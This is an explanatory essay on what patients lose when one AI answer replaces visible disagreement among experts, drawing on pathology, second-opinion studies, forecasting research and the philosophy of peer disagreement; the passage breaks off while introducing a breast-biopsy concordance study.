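# What is lost when a single AI answer replaces visible disagreement among experts

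## What experts' separate opinions show that a single answer does not

Experts who judge the same case separately do not always agree, and a person who hears all of them learns from how they divide. Suppose nine pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from tissue under a microscope, each examine the same slide from a patient's biopsy. Six call it cancer and three do not. An AI chatbot given the same case answers "cancer".

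If six of nine pathologists see cancer in a tissue sample and a chatbot tells the patient only "cancer", that answer may well be right. But the patient can't tell whether all nine agreed or the vote was five to four. If all nine saw cancer, the patient has little reason to delay surgery. At six to three, there is a case for a further stain, a new sample or a specialist in that tissue before surgery. The three dissenting reports are also worth reading, since each presumably explains what the pathologist thought the tissue was instead, and why.

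Few patients hear from nine pathologists, and those who consult fewer may not learn that the nine disagree. Of the 36 possible pairs, 18 have one member from each camp, so a patient who consulted two of the nine at random would see the disagreement half the time. A patient who consulted three would see it three times in four. A patient who consulted only one would see no disagreement, just as with the chatbot's single answer, and would have a one-in-three chance of being told that the slide did not show cancer.

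When six of nine experts judge a slide to be cancer, the split is an *uncertainty signal*, which is anything a person sees that helps them tell a reliable answer from an unreliable one. It doesn't mean the chance of cancer is two in three, because the three dissenters might be the ones who specialise in this kind of tissue, or all nine might have learned the same mistaken rule. The slide is hypothetical, but such disagreement is common. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites figures for breast biopsies on which pathologists reached 75.3% agreement overall but only 48% on atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells.

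### Basic terms

The chatbot in the example runs on a *large language model*, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might follow. The software selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Before the chatbot gave its one-word diagnosis, the model might have put 60% on "cancer" and 30% on "benign", and the user saw only the selected word. These probabilities look like degrees of confidence, but they may not correspond to anything about the patient.

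After this first training, a model only continues text, and may well continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore add *post-training*, further training that rewards the model for answers that people prefer or that prove correct. This gets the model to answer questions, and it also affects how readily the model commits to one answer.

Two judgments are *independent* when one being wrong does not make the other more likely to be wrong. Two pathologists who have never met may still misread the same slide because they learned from the same textbook. *Error correlation* is the degree to which judges err on the same cases, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). If the correlation among the nine pathologists were 1, they would all be right or all be wrong on every slide. Nine reports would provide no more evidence than one, and a six-to-three split could not occur. If the correlation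 were 0, and each pathologist were right more often than not, a unanimous panel would be very strong evidence. Real panels fall between these extremes, as do panels of AI models, which may share errors of their own.

A doctor or a model is well *calibrated* if stated confidence matches accuracy, so that answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One slide is not enough to check this. We have to collect every slide on which the chatbot answered "cancer, 70% sure", find out what the tissue really was, and see whether about 70% were cancer. A patient with a well-calibrated percentage might have less need of the nine opinions, so it matters a good deal whether AI systems can provide one.

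### Who asks AI about medicine

Many people put medical questions to chatbots, so it matters when an answer leaves out disagreement among doctors. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* studied 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that an opt-in panel of Americans shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the largest of its 28 subjects, accounting for one conversation in ten. That share peaked at about one in eight around five and six in the morning, when few people could reach one doctor or compare the opinions of two.

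Surveys find that between a quarter and a third of American adults use AI for health, depending on the question. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, including 44% of people under 30 and 17% of those 65 and over. In a May 2026 poll by the health policy organisation KFF (2026), 29% of adults said they used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

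Pew found that a quarter of all adults use chatbots to find out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand laboratory results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. It also found that 22% use them to learn more about a diagnosis that a doctor has already made. This last group is the closest to a patient who types one pathologist's report into a chatbot. Some of them are in effect asking a program for a *second opinion*, which usually means another expert's judgment on a case that one expert has already judged. Physicians are divided about this use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 40% would never or rarely want patients to seek second opinions from AI, and 37% would sometimes or definitely want it.

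AI has not displaced doctors as a source of health advice. In a poll from February and March 2026, KFF (2026) found that 32% of adults had asked AI about their physical or mental health in the past year, while 80% had asked a health professional. According to YouGov, 8% of Americans turn to AI first for health guidance, compared with 24% who start with a search engine and 22% who start with a professional. Some people turn to AI partly because they have trouble seeing a professional. Of those who had used AI for health advice, 19% told KFF that the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18% said the same about having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment.

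Some people who consult AI also use more than one system. A survey reported in EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* found that 84% of consumers who use AI for health information use ChatGPT and 49% use Google's Gemini. Those shares add up to 133%, so at least 33% use both, though not necessarily for the same question.

Among physicians who answered the American Medical Association's question about their own practice in early 2026, 72% used AI for at least one task, up from 48% in 2024. The most common task was summarising medical research and standards of care, which 39% did. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis.

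OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions for health professionals, provides a larger body of evidence. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published a study of its use in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. As Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) recounts, 952,008 American clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent the service about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that time. Among physicians, those within ten years of graduation used it most relative to their share of the workforce.

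In the study, about a third of physicians' questions concerned treatment and fewer than one in seven concerned diagnosis, so the slide in the example represents a minority of what physicians ask. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of the questions fell outside the physician's own field. A physician might otherwise have taken these questions to one or two colleagues in that field. *OpenEvidence* (2026), on the French-language site Iamedicale, points out that physicians are also least able to check the replies to such questions. The study measured use, not accuracy, and three of its authors work for the company.

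### The argument

The worry about single AI answers can be set out as an argument with five premises.

1. Disagreement among experts carries information about how uncertain a matter is.
2. A single AI answer leaves that disagreement out.
3. Nothing else in the answer supplies the same information.
4. People would have used the information if they had seen it.
5. AI replaces the occasions on which they would have seen it.

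Therefore, people lose something of value when a single AI answer takes the place of several experts.

This argument does not depend on how accurate AI is. A chatbot could be right more often than any of the nine pathologists and still leave its users unable to tell the doubtful slides from the clear ones. Each of the five premises may hold for some patients and questions and fail for others, so the size of the loss depends on how often all five hold together. That could be much less often than any one of them holds alone. If each held in four cases out of five, independently of the rest, all five would hold in about one case in three.

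The first premise requires that a slide on which pathologists divide six to three be more doubtful, on the whole, than one on which they are unanimous. But experts can also disagree for reasons that have little to do with the patient, such as haste or a badly worded request. Borgohain and Mariathas give some reason to doubt the premise. In their data, physicians grading chatbots' replies to medical questions disagreed more often when a case lacked needed information, but no more often when medicine had no settled answer.

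On the second premise, the example limits the reply to one word, which leaves no room to mention the split. But real chatbots write paragraphs, and a model could in principle write that pathologists would probably disagree about a slide like this one.

The third premise is broader, because an answer can convey doubt without mentioning pathologists. It might include a percentage with the diagnosis, or a recommendation to have the slide read again before surgery. If such remarks appeared for the doubtful slides and not the clear ones, they would convey much of the same information as the six-to-three count. OpenAI reports "meaningful gains" in how well one of its models explains uncertainty, so AI answers may already be starting to convey this doubt in another form.

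The fourth premise concerns the reader of the answer. A patient who would have booked the surgery without further tests or thought, even after learning of the split, loses nothing by not learning of it. The patient might still have wanted to know, but that is a different kind of value. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a small survey in which only 12 of the 63 people who had used chatbots for health information cross-checked what they got. Many people may not look for disagreement even when it is easy to find.

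The fifth premise compares what people do now with what they would have done without AI. It holds for a patient who asks a chatbot instead of sending the slide to a second pathologist, but not for one who would have stopped at the first report. That patient would never have seen the other eight opinions, and gains one by asking the chatbot. The loss is also smaller if a second pathologist would seldom have changed the diagnosis. A survey by West Health (2026) and the polling company Gallup found that more than half of those who recently used AI for health advice did so before or after seeing a doctor. This is evidence against the premise, because it suggests that many people use AI in addition to expert opinion rather than in place of it.

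## When disagreement among experts is evidence of uncertainty

When nine pathologists split six to three over whether a slide shows cancer, at least three of them are wrong, whichever side is right. If all nine agreed, that wouldn't guarantee a correct diagnosis, because they could all be wrong.

This is the simplest case for the first premise, that disagreement among experts is evidence of how uncertain a matter is. It assumes that the experts are all answering the same question and that it has a right answer. The patient also can't work out what to do next from the disagreement alone, because that depends on why the pathologists disagree.

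### Why experts disagree

Experts sometimes disagree because they lack information about a case and each fills the gap differently. Suppose a biopsy took very little tissue. One pathologist may assume that the rest of the lump looks like the fragment on the slide, and another may suspect that it looks worse. A patient who learns why they disagree can ask for a second biopsy, which might settle the matter.

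There is good evidence that physicians disagree more when information is missing. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations that OpenAI built for testing chatbots. In it, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments about whether a chatbot's reply in a conversation met a given criterion. Usually two physicians judged the same reply against the same criterion, and overall they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. The graders disagreed 28.0% of the time when the conversation left out information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% when it contained no uncertainty.

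Experts may also have all the facts about a patient and still disagree because research has not settled which treatment works. For decades, doctors disagreed about whether to give corticosteroids to people with serious head injuries, and the existing trials were too small to settle the question. In 2004, CRASH, an international trial with about 10,000 patients, found that the drugs increased deaths. A family that heard two doctors disagree in 1995 could have inferred that nobody knew whether the drugs helped, and that no further test on the patient would resolve it.

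Disagreement of this kind did not show up in HealthBench. Physicians disagreed 13.4% of the time when the only uncertainty lay in the medicine itself, almost exactly as often as when there was no uncertainty. This seems to count against the first premise, because unsettled questions are among those on which people most need a warning. But the physicians were grading replies, not treating patients. Two doctors who would prescribe different drugs can easily agree that a reply should admit that the evidence is mixed. Of HealthBench's seven groups of criteria, the one on hedging produced the least disagreement. The result shows that physicians largely agree on how to talk about unsettled medicine, but it doesn't show how often they disagree about the medicine itself.

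Experts also disagree because their judgments vary randomly, so the same expert may judge the same case differently on different days. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a 2017 study by Jackson and colleagues, in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had already diagnosed. On slides with atypia, the borderline category, they agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Two pathologists may therefore well disagree even when neither has a reason that the other lacks.

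Even so, the patient can learn something from random variation. A pathologist whose impression of a slide shifts a little from day to day will still call an obvious cancer a cancer, and will change the diagnosis only if the slide lies near the dividing line between two categories. The patient may therefore infer from a changed diagnosis that the case is a close call and that another reading is worth having. In HealthBench, physicians similarly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split over the ones in between. That pattern is partly a result of the arithmetic, however, because the same marks determined both how good a reply was and how much the physicians disagreed about it.

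Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in physicians' marks by source. Differences between the criteria accounted for 15.8%, and differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, for only 2.4%. The remaining 81.8% was tied to particular cases. Following *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, they treat this remainder as a mixture of each physician's own way of reacting to particular cases and variation within one physician from one occasion to the next. No physician judged the same case twice, so they could not separate the two and tell how much of the disagreement was random.

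The 81.8% remainder also includes real differences in quality between the replies, because the calculation had no separate term for the reply. It therefore does not show that four-fifths of medical judgment is noise. The differences in quality were considerable. Physicians passed 77% of the replies, so two of them marking at random at that rate would have disagreed about 35% of the time, or about 30% after allowing for some criteria being harder than others. They actually disagreed 22.5% of the time. The small share for strictness supports the first premise, because it means that a split seldom arises merely from one doctor being hard to please. Still, most of the disagreement has no known cause. The labels for missing and unsettled information together explained about 3% of it.

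### Differences in values

Two oncologists may both put the chance that a cancer will return at 10% and still give different advice, because one thinks that risk justifies chemotherapy and the other does not. Their disagreement here is not evidence that the facts are in doubt. It is more useful for the patient to ask each doctor for their estimate of the risk, since how much risk to accept is partly the patient's decision.

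*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found persistent disagreement of this kind among psychiatrists. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary people with mental-health problems, ranging from attention difficulties to suicidal thoughts, and collected replies from four AI models. Three psychiatrists practised using the rating scale together for 90 minutes. Each then separately rated all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as correctness, empathy and likelihood of harm, without knowing which model had written each reply. Only about 27% of the variation in the ratings reflected differences between the replies. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error.

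The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply stated the chatbot's limits. One of them, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4. Interviews afterwards showed that their scores differed because Expert C gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. For Expert A, it was enough that a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

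A user who saw one of these splits would learn very little about the reply, because nearly every reply produced the same split. Disagreement can signal uncertainty only if there is more of it on some cases than on others. A constant gap reflects a difference in standards rather than uncertainty about a particular case.

Averaging the ratings hides why the experts disagreed. A 4 and a 2 average to 3, which suggests a mediocre reply, although neither psychiatrist thought it mediocre. Expert A thought it was good, and Expert C thought it lacked a particular sentence. A developer who saw only the 3 would not know to add that sentence. The average also depends on who happens to be on the panel. Two psychiatrists like Expert A and one like Expert C would produce 3.3, and the reverse would produce 2.7.

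A larger panel would not solve this problem, because more raters would only measure the profession's mix of standards more precisely. Jafari says in Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* that averaging steers a model "toward no one's ideal at all". When the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, the psychiatrists also split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness.

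But by the paper's measure, the average of the three psychiatrists' ratings was about twice as reliable as one psychiatrist's rating, because averaging cancels some of the random error, though it cannot cancel a difference in standards.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects incompatible clinical philosophies. The evidence for this is strong on boundaries but weaker elsewhere. The psychiatrists' ratings differed by an average of 0.60 points for replies to suicidal users, compared with 0.46 for replies to users with attention difficulties, and the researchers suggest that the psychiatrists tolerated different amounts of risk. But Expert B, who cared most about empathy, argued that a cold reply makes people close the chat and not try again. An experiment could test that claim, so some of what looks like a difference in values may be a lack of evidence. There were also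 only three psychiatrists, and each rated every reply once, so it is impossible to know how consistent each psychiatrist's own ratings would have been.

*SAFE-Teen* (2026) evaluated how chatbots talk to adolescents about mental health. Its clinicians also found it hard to agree on the right balance between approaches to safety, even after two sessions to align their ratings. The researchers put this down to differences in values, priorities and assumptions.

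### Differences in competence and in interest

If three pathologists on a panel dissent from the majority's reading of a slide, and only those three are specialists, the split reflects the panel's uneven expertise more than any ambiguity in the slide, and the patient would do better to follow the three. In general, disagreement between people who know a subject and people who don't is not evidence that the subject is uncertain.

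Outsiders often can't tell who is competent, and competence can change with circumstances. Goodspeed (2022) compared economists' inflation forecasts with those of American consumers from 1946 to 2022. The economists were more accurate on average, but only because of periods when inflation was low and stable. When it was high or changing course, the average consumer's forecast was more accurate. A layperson deciding whom to trust therefore needs the experts' record on similar cases, which is much harder to find than their overall record.

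Some disagreement among experts exists because somebody paid for it. From the 1950s onwards, American cigarette companies funded scientists who questioned whether smoking causes cancer, and kept doing so long after most researchers had concluded that it does. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe this in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). In 1969 a tobacco executive wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". A smoker who read a newspaper article with one scientist on each side would have inferred far more uncertainty than there was.

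When experts disagree, a layperson should ask how the whole field divides, rather than how many speakers each side has sent, and should also ask who employs the dissenters. A financial interest doesn't prove that a dissenter is wrong, but the dissenter might have said the same thing whatever the evidence showed, so their dissent tells us little. Interests can also produce agreement. If every surgeon a patient consults earns money from operations, their unanimous advice to operate deserves some of the same suspicion.

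A count of six to three looks the same in all these cases, so even when the split is informative, the count conveys only part of the information. The patient can tell the cases apart only by hearing the experts' reasons or knowing something about the experts.

### Whether a wider split means more mistakes

If the first premise is right, experts should make more mistakes on the cases that divide them. In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked at 500 chest X-rays on which five radiologists had separately marked the signs of twelve conditions. The majority verdict counted as correct. Three other radiologists matched it about 95% of the time where the five had been unanimous, and about 63% where they had split three to two.

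The splits were not accidents of who was on the panel. If they had been, the other radiologists would have matched the majority about as often on the divided X-rays as on the rest, but they matched it less often. The result doesn't show that radiologists misdiagnosed more of the patients whose X-rays divided them, because the comparison treated the majority's reading as correct, and a majority of three in five may be wrong.

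Testing expert disagreement against the truth requires a field where the answer eventually becomes known and doesn't depend on what the experts think. Economic forecasting is such a field, and economists have long argued about whether the spread of forecasts measures uncertainty. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, used an American survey that asked forecasters for a single figure for, say, next year's inflation, and for the probability that inflation would fall in each of several ranges. They could therefore compare how far forecasters differed from one another with how unsure each forecaster was.

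Experts can agree and still be very uncertain. Two economists may both forecast 2% inflation while thinking that anything from 0% to 4% is quite possible. Zarnowitz and Lambros found that the spread among forecasters' single-figure predictions tended to understate the uncertainty shown by the probabilities they gave to different outcomes. But the spread and the uncertainty generally rose and fell together, so disagreement was real, though weak, evidence of uncertainty.

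Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, explained what the spread leaves out. They divided each forecaster's error into a common part, due to events that affect everybody's forecast alike, and an individual part. When we compare two forecasts, the common part cancels, because it puts both of them off by the same amount. Only the individual parts appear as disagreement. This gives a simple formula:

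uncertainty = disagreement + variance of the common shocks

Variance here is the average squared size of the shocks that forecasters expect. The spread between forecasts can reflect only a small part of their actual error. Suppose three economists forecast inflation of 1.8%, 2.0% and 2.2%, and it turns out to be 4.5%. Their errors are 2.7, 2.5 and 2.3 points, and the average of the squared errors is 6.28. Of this, 6.25 comes from their average error of 2.5 points, and 0.03, less than half a percent of the total, comes from the differences between their forecasts.

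The formula implies that disagreement is a good guide to uncertainty when common shocks are small, as in a forecast for next month in a calm economy, but a poor one when large shocks could affect everyone at once. A later paper, *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026), does a related calculation, pooling all the forecasters' probabilities into one distribution. The variance of the pool equals the average variance of the individual forecasters' distributions plus the variance of their central forecasts. With inflation at its target, the average individual variance made up nine-tenths of the total, so someone who saw only the differences between central forecasts would have seen a tenth of the uncertainty. When inflation was below the target, forecasters disagreed more, though each stayed as confident as before.

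### How experts can agree and all be wrong

The example with three economists is close to what happened in 2021. The Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2021 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2021) collected predictions from 36 forecasters. Their median forecast for that year's core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was 2.3%, but the actual figure was 4.5%. According to Furman (2022), the group as a whole had put the chance of core inflation exceeding 4% at 0.5%.

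Asking a second group of experts would not have helped predict inflation during the pandemic. The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) compared private forecasters with the officials who set American interest rates and found that their predictions moved closely together throughout. Both groups' forecasts for the following year were off by about 0.3 percentage points on average before the pandemic, and by about 1.4 or 1.5 from 2020 to 2023.

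Asking the forecasters how sure they were wouldn't have helped either, because they gave the actual outcome hardly any chance. One miss can't prove that a probability of 0.5% was unreasonable, since events that unlikely do sometimes happen. And as the Chicago Fed points out, a well-founded forecast can fail because of an event like the invasion of Ukraine. But the officials' forecasts in December 2021, when the surge was well under way, were again far too low. They predicted 2.7% for 2022, and the actual figure was 4.7%.

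The Chicago Fed notes that officials and private forecasters use similar frameworks for understanding inflation, which may be why so many of them made the same mistake. They may also have had similar experiences. *Who Saw It Coming?* reports that from early 2021 on, people over 60, who had lived through the inflation of the 1970s, expected higher inflation than younger people did. Households in general forecast inflation better than the professionals between 2020 and 2024, although they had done worse before. Someone who looked only at economists would have seen agreement and missed the useful disagreement, which came from people with less expertise and different memories.

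Experts can also agree because none of them knows anything specific. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models this mathematically. As everyone's latest information gets older, each forecaster relies more on the long-run average, which is the same for all of them, so their forecasts converge even as uncertainty rises. Similarly, nine doctors who had to diagnose a patient from only the word "headache" might all name the most common cause because they had so little information.

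*Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty* (2023) used monthly data from 1977 to 2020 to identify periods when uncertainty rose while disagreement among consumers fell. These periods preceded large and lasting economic contractions. The economic effects were different when uncertainty and disagreement rose together. So the most damaging kind of uncertainty can be one that disagreement doesn't reveal.

For the slide, the most obvious common shock is a needle that missed the tumour. All nine pathologists would then correctly report healthy tissue, even though the patient has cancer. Seeing how experts divide doesn't protect against this sort of mistake, so no protection is lost when a single AI answer leaves out their agreement. The first premise is therefore safer as a claim about splits than as a claim about unanimity.

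### What experts should make of a dissenting colleague

Philosophers have asked what experts themselves should do when they learn that an equally good judge disagrees. This matters here because, if a colleague's dissent gives a pathologist no reason for doubt, it is hard to see why it should give the patient one. An *epistemic peer* is someone who has the same evidence and is equally likely to judge it correctly. Adam Elga, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), and David Christensen, in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), argue that we should move our opinions a long way towards those of a peer who disagrees.

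1. Before you compared diagnoses, you thought that if you and your colleague disagreed about a slide, each of you would be equally likely to be right.
2. The fact that you now disagree gives you no reason to think that the mistake is your colleague's.
3. Your own reading of the slide can't give you such a reason either, because that reading is what is in dispute.

Therefore, you should think it just as likely that you are the one who is wrong, and change your confidence accordingly.

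If you were 80% confident of cancer and your colleague was 20% confident, you should both end up near 50%. Christensen gives the example of two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who work out the per-person share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. It seems plain that neither should remain confident in their own answer.

Elga supports the second and third premises by asking what would happen without them. If a pathologist were entitled to favour her own reading whenever she and her colleague disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements she could conclude that she was the better pathologist, because by her own judgement she had been right nearly every time. It is absurd that she could establish this by checking the diagnoses only against her own opinion, so she can't have been entitled to favour her own reading.

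Defenders of the argument accept that it has limits. If the friend at the restaurant says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, you don't need to change your answer at all. You never thought your friend would be as likely as you to be right if they gave an answer like that, so the first premise fails. Elga adds that in disputes over morality or politics, people often disagree about so many related matters that they don't regard each other as peers. The psychiatrists who disagreed about boundaries may be in this position. Expert A has little reason to move towards Expert C's rating, because it follows from a standard that Expert A rejects.

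Thomas Kelly rejects the third premise. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), he argues that what experts should believe after discovering a disagreement depends on both the original evidence and their opinions. Suppose a tissue sample supports a 20% chance of cancer. One pathologist reads it correctly and says 20%, while the other misreads it and says 80%. If both must now move to 50%, their conclusion depends only on the two opinions and no longer on the tissue. Or suppose the tissue supports 30%, and the pathologists carelessly arrive at 70% and 90%. Splitting the difference would give them 80%, and it would be strange if learning of each other's bad judgment made that conclusion reasonable.

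The usual reply is that the pathologist who read the slide correctly can't rely on that fact, because her correct reading feels to her just as the misreading feels to her colleague. Philosophers still disagree about whether a person who has in fact understood her evidence correctly can be justified by it, even when she has good reason to suspect that she has misunderstood it.

Which side of this debate is right matters less for the patient than for the pathologists, because the patient can't read the slide and the experts' opinions are nearly all the evidence they have. Kelly accepts that the opinions of many independent peers can outweigh the original evidence, so both sides would advise the patient to be less confident after hearing of a split. Kelly's argument also gives the patient a reason to ask the experts to explain their opinions, since a lone dissenter who can point to something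 in the tissue that eight others overlooked may be right.

### Experts who follow other experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asks how someone who knows little about a subject, such as a patient, can choose between experts who contradict each other. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and assessments, signs of interest or bias, and past record. He thinks past record may be the best of these, because a layperson can sometimes check it. For example, anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted, without understanding the astronomer's method.

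Goldman is more sceptical about counting how many experts are on each side. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them repeating the guru's opinion is no more evidence for it than the guru's word alone, because they would have repeated it even if it were false.

Suppose that a slide is as likely as not to show cancer, and that a first pathologist, who is right 80% of the time, says that it does. The odds of cancer are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If a second pathologist of equal skill examines the slide independently and also says cancer, the odds quadruple to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the second pathologist signs whatever the first one wrote, the probability stays at 80%, because she would have said "cancer" whether or not it was there.

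In *When Experts Disagree* (2006), David Coady replies that a follower may still add evidence, because she chose whom to follow. If the second pathologist is good at recognising good pathologists, her decision to rely on the first is evidence that the first is good. This is a fair point when the patient knows little about the first pathologist, but it has less force when the patient already knows that the first is right 80% of the time. Also, a hundred followers who all chose the same leader because the leader is famous add little more evidence than one follower would.

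In *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), Jennifer Lackey makes a different objection, that few experts follow others blindly. A competent pathologist who relies on a colleague's report still watches for signs of error and would speak up if she saw any. Suppose she goes along with 95% of the first pathologist's correct diagnoses but only 70% of the mistaken ones. Her agreement still raises the probability of cancer from 80% to about 84%, though an independent judgment would raise it to 94%. Goldman's argument allows for this, since he requires only that a second expert be more likely to agree with a true opinion than with a false one.

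With the same numbers, if an independent pathologist of equal skill disagrees with the first, the two opinions cancel out and the probability of cancer returns to 50%. But if the second pathologist usually goes along with her colleague and disagrees this time, the probability falls to 40%, because she is six times as likely to disagree when her colleague is wrong as when her colleague is right. So if the second pathologist read the first one's report before looking at the slide, her agreement should give the patient less confidence in the first diagnosis, and her disagreement should raise more doubt about it.

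## How often a second opinion changes a diagnosis

Best Doctors, an American programme, lets employees ask a specialist to review their case free of charge. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) reports that among 6,791 patients who sought a second opinion through the programme, the specialists changed the diagnosis in 15% of cases and the treatment in 37%.

Published figures for how often a second opinion changes something range from about 5% to 88%. Much of that range comes from differences in which patients the researchers studied and what they counted as a change. These figures bear on the argument's fifth premise, that AI replaces occasions when people would have seen experts disagree.

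### The Mayo Clinic's 88%

The highest figure comes from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. It announced in 2017 that as many as 88% of patients who came for a second opinion received "a new or refined diagnosis". The news agency UPI shortened this to "a new diagnosis", although the figure also includes patients whose diagnosis was only refined.

Researchers at the clinic compared the diagnoses of 286 patients before and after primary care providers referred them to its general internal medicine division in 2009 and 2010. The sample included every patient referred by a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and an equal number chosen at random from those referred by physicians. The clinic's doctors confirmed the original diagnosis for 12% of the patients, refined it for 66% and changed it completely for 21%.

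The 88% counts everyone outside the 12%, including patients whose diagnosis was refined, but a refined diagnosis need not involve any disagreement. Suppose a family doctor refers a patient with anaemia of unknown cause, and the specialists find a bleeding ulcer. The patient has learned a great deal, but the specialists have not contradicted the family doctor. The two doctors clearly reached different diagnoses only in the 21%.

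Even the 21% rate does not apply to ordinary patients, because family doctors tend to refer people whose illnesses puzzle them. James Naessens, who led the study, told HuffPost that nobody should conclude from it that 20% of all diagnoses are wrong. The specialists probably also had test results that the family doctors lacked, so some diagnoses may have changed because of new evidence rather than because two doctors judged the same evidence differently.

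### Patients who ask for a second opinion themselves

*Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of patients who sought a second opinion on their own initiative. In the studies that covered medicine in general, second doctors confirmed the diagnosis for 50 to 57% of patients, clarified it for 17% and changed it for 13 to 15%. This confirmation rate is more than four times the Mayo Clinic's, presumably because most of these patients arrived with a definite diagnosis rather than an unsolved problem.

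Among cancer patients, second opinions change the diagnosis even less often, but they often change the recommended treatment. Of the 588 Best Doctors patients with cancer or blood diseases, 5% received a different diagnosis and 27% received a different treatment recommendation.

*Impact of Second Opinions in Breast Cancer Diagnostics and Treatment* (Heeg, Civil and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern at the Netherlands Cancer Institute in Amsterdam. Among 470 breast cancer patients who had not yet begun treatment, the second opinion differed from the first in at least one way for 45%. For 29%, there was a major discrepancy, meaning one that would probably change the patient's treatment or prognosis.

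The second opinion changed a malignant diagnosis to a benign one in only two of the 470 cases. Most of the major discrepancies concerned treatment. Of 334 patients whose plans Heeg and colleagues could compare, 76 switched between having surgery first and drug treatment first. Of 81 who had a breast removed, 31 had a different plan for immediate reconstruction. The researchers compared the first hospital's proposal with the treatment the patient eventually received, so some of these differences may reflect the patient's wishes or what each hospital could offer.

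New tests account for part of the 45%. More than a third of the patients had at least one further biopsy in Amsterdam, and 54% of those had a discrepancy, compared with 40% of patients who had no further biopsy. Either the biopsies revealed something new, or the doctors ordered them in cases that already looked doubtful. But the 40% rate suggests that the doctors also disagreed about evidence both hospitals had.

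Greenfield and colleagues write in their summary that discrepancies had a potentially major impact on patients "in up to 58% of cases", a figure as easy to misread as the 88%. It comes from a Dutch study of 188 people with lung cancer, in which researchers found 91 discrepancies and judged 53 of them potentially serious. Those 53 are 58% of the discrepancies, but the figure falls to 28% when measured against the number of patients.

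*Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* (Lipitz-Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 120 second opinions from 2018 at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, with 30 for each of four kinds of cancer. The researchers judged that the second opinion had led to better treatment for 42 patients, or 35%. The share ranged from 23% for bowel cancer and for myeloma (a bone marrow cancer) to 57% for head and neck cancers. The centre changed the diagnosis in 13 of the 42 cases. In the other 29, it confirmed the diagnosis but recommended a different treatment.

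The highest rates of disagreement over treatment come from orthopaedics. In *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany*, Weyerstraß, Prediger and colleagues (2020) studied 1,414 patients, most with knee, spine, hip or shoulder problems. Independent specialists reviewed each patient's scans and records without meeting the patient. They did not confirm the first recommendation in about 65% of all cases and 74% of knee cases.

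Jahanzeb reviewed 60 papers on cancer patients who sought second opinions and found rates of change of up to 69%, but considered the rates too variable for firm conclusions. In most of these studies, doctors disagreed about treatment more often than about diagnosis. A patient who gets two opinions is therefore more likely to meet a disagreement about treatment than one like the pathologists' six-to-three split over whether a slide shows cancer. Disagreements about treatment may also reflect the doctors' values more than doubt about the facts.

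### Many pathologists, the same slides

Measuring how often doctors differ over identical evidence requires giving the same case to many of them. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, did this with 240 breast biopsies and 115 American pathologists. Each pathologist read 60 slides, one per biopsy, without knowing anyone else's diagnosis. The researchers compared every reading with the diagnosis that a panel of three experts had settled on after discussion.

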